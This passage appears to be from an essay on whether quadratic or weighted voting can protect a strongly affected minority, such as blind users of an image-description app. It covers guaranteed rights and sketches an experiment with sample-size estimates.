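If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with more weighted votes also has the higher total of f across all voters, because adding up the weights on each side is the same as comparing the gains from one option with the losses. For example, if face descriptions are worth 5 to each of 20 blind users and blocking them is worth 1 to each of 80 sighted users, the blind users win 100 to 80.

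It is hard to determine how much weight each person's vote should get. Quadratic voting avoids this problem by having voters show how much they care, but this reveals their priorities rather than their stakes. Weighting votes by stakes would protect a blind user who is too resigned to spend many tokens, provided they still voted, but someone would have to judge how much each person stood to lose. Neither approach helps a person who misunderstands the issue and votes against their own interests.

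### Interests that shouldn't depend on a vote

Some interests may be too important to leave to any voting rule. If a blind person uses an app to read the dose on a medicine bottle, it seems wrong for that help to depend on how other users spend their tokens. Accessibility laws already treat some needs this way, so visitors to a public building don't vote on whether it should have a ramp.

The voting experiments strengthen this argument, because minorities often lost even where they did fairly well. In the laboratory, they won no more than about a quarter of the proposals. In the simulations, they won at least one proposition in about a third of the California electorates. Those rates may be good for settling competing preferences, but they would be far too low for protecting a basic need.

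Casella and colleagues accept that legal rights can prevent abuses, but argue that they don't help when a majority systematically neglects what a minority wants without violating its basic rights. A group could have every legal protection and still lose every vote about which features to improve next. Posner and Weyl are more critical of legal guarantees, which they say "badly misfire".

Brighouse and Fleurbaey see rights and voting as compatible. If people's power over a decision should depend on their stake in it, they should have full control over matters that affect only them, such as what they think or where they live, and rights provide this control. When an action also affects others, those others should have some say, and the right may need limits.

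Using the app to read a medicine label affects almost nobody except the person taking the medicine, so there is a good case for guaranteeing that use. Describing a stranger's face also affects the stranger. A company could guarantee a minimum description, such as how many people are in a picture and whether they are smiling, and let people vote on more revealing details.

Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list of guarantees. If the company decides alone, it may leave out anything expensive or controversial. If users vote on the list, the minority has the same problem as before. An independent body could draw it up, but it would need a way to make the company comply. Guarantees work best for a few needs that are easy to define, so the voting rule still matters for many decisions.

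### A test with affected and unaffected voters

Researchers could test whether quadratic voting helps a strongly affected minority by recruiting blind and sighted users of the same app and randomly assigning them to quadratic voting, weighted voting, or one-person-one-vote. Everyone in the first two groups would get the same number of tokens to spend on the same six yes-or-no issues. Some issues should matter mainly to blind users, some mainly to sighted users, and some about equally to both.

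The researchers would measure stakes before anyone saw the ballot. For face descriptions, they could time participants as they looked for a friend in a set of photographs, with and without the descriptions, and count their mistakes. They could also ask how often participants needed to do this and whether they had another way to do it. To measure sighted users' stake in privacy, the researchers should ask how often other people photograph them and what harm a description could do. An outside panel including blind and sighted people could put these stakes on a common scale without knowing how anyone voted.

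Participants would separately rate how strongly they felt about each issue. Comparing both measures with the tokens they spent would show whether the ballot captured how much participants had at stake or only how strongly they felt. The researchers should also follow up with people who agreed to take part but didn't vote, since they may have the least hope of winning.

Everyone could first answer yes or no on each issue, as Casella and Sanchez's participants did. This would also give a one-person, one-vote result for the token arms. A separate one-vote arm would still be useful because people who know they have only one vote per issue may pay attention to different things or not bother to vote.

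The researchers could then draw thousands of electorates of 100 people from each arm, some with 40 blind and 60 sighted voters and others with 20 and 80, without running a new experiment. For each issue, they would record how often the blind users won when they had more at stake in total than the sighted users, and how often they won when they had less. Under a good rule, the blind users would win often in the first case and rarely in the second. Comparing quadratic voting with one person, one vote would show whether expressing intensity helped, and comparing it with weighted voting would show whether taking the square root helped.

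A test that simulates many electorates still needs many participants. Suppose 40 blind users with 16 tokens each face 60 sighted users who spread their tokens evenly over the six issues. If the blind users care about only one issue, they win it by 160 votes to 98, a margin that even a small experiment would detect. If they divide their tokens evenly among three issues, they lose each by 98 to 92. With only 40 blind and 60 sighted participants in the arm, and individual votes that typically vary by about one vote from the group's average, the sampling error in the margin would be about 10 votes. That is larger than the 6-vote margin, so the experiment could easily get the winner wrong.

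With 200 blind and 300 sighted participants per arm, the error would fall to about 4.5 votes. The three arms would then need 1,500 people, three times the minimum OpenAI expected each grant project to involve. The company should also agree in advance to carry out at least one of the results, so that participants have a reason to vote as if the feature depended on it.
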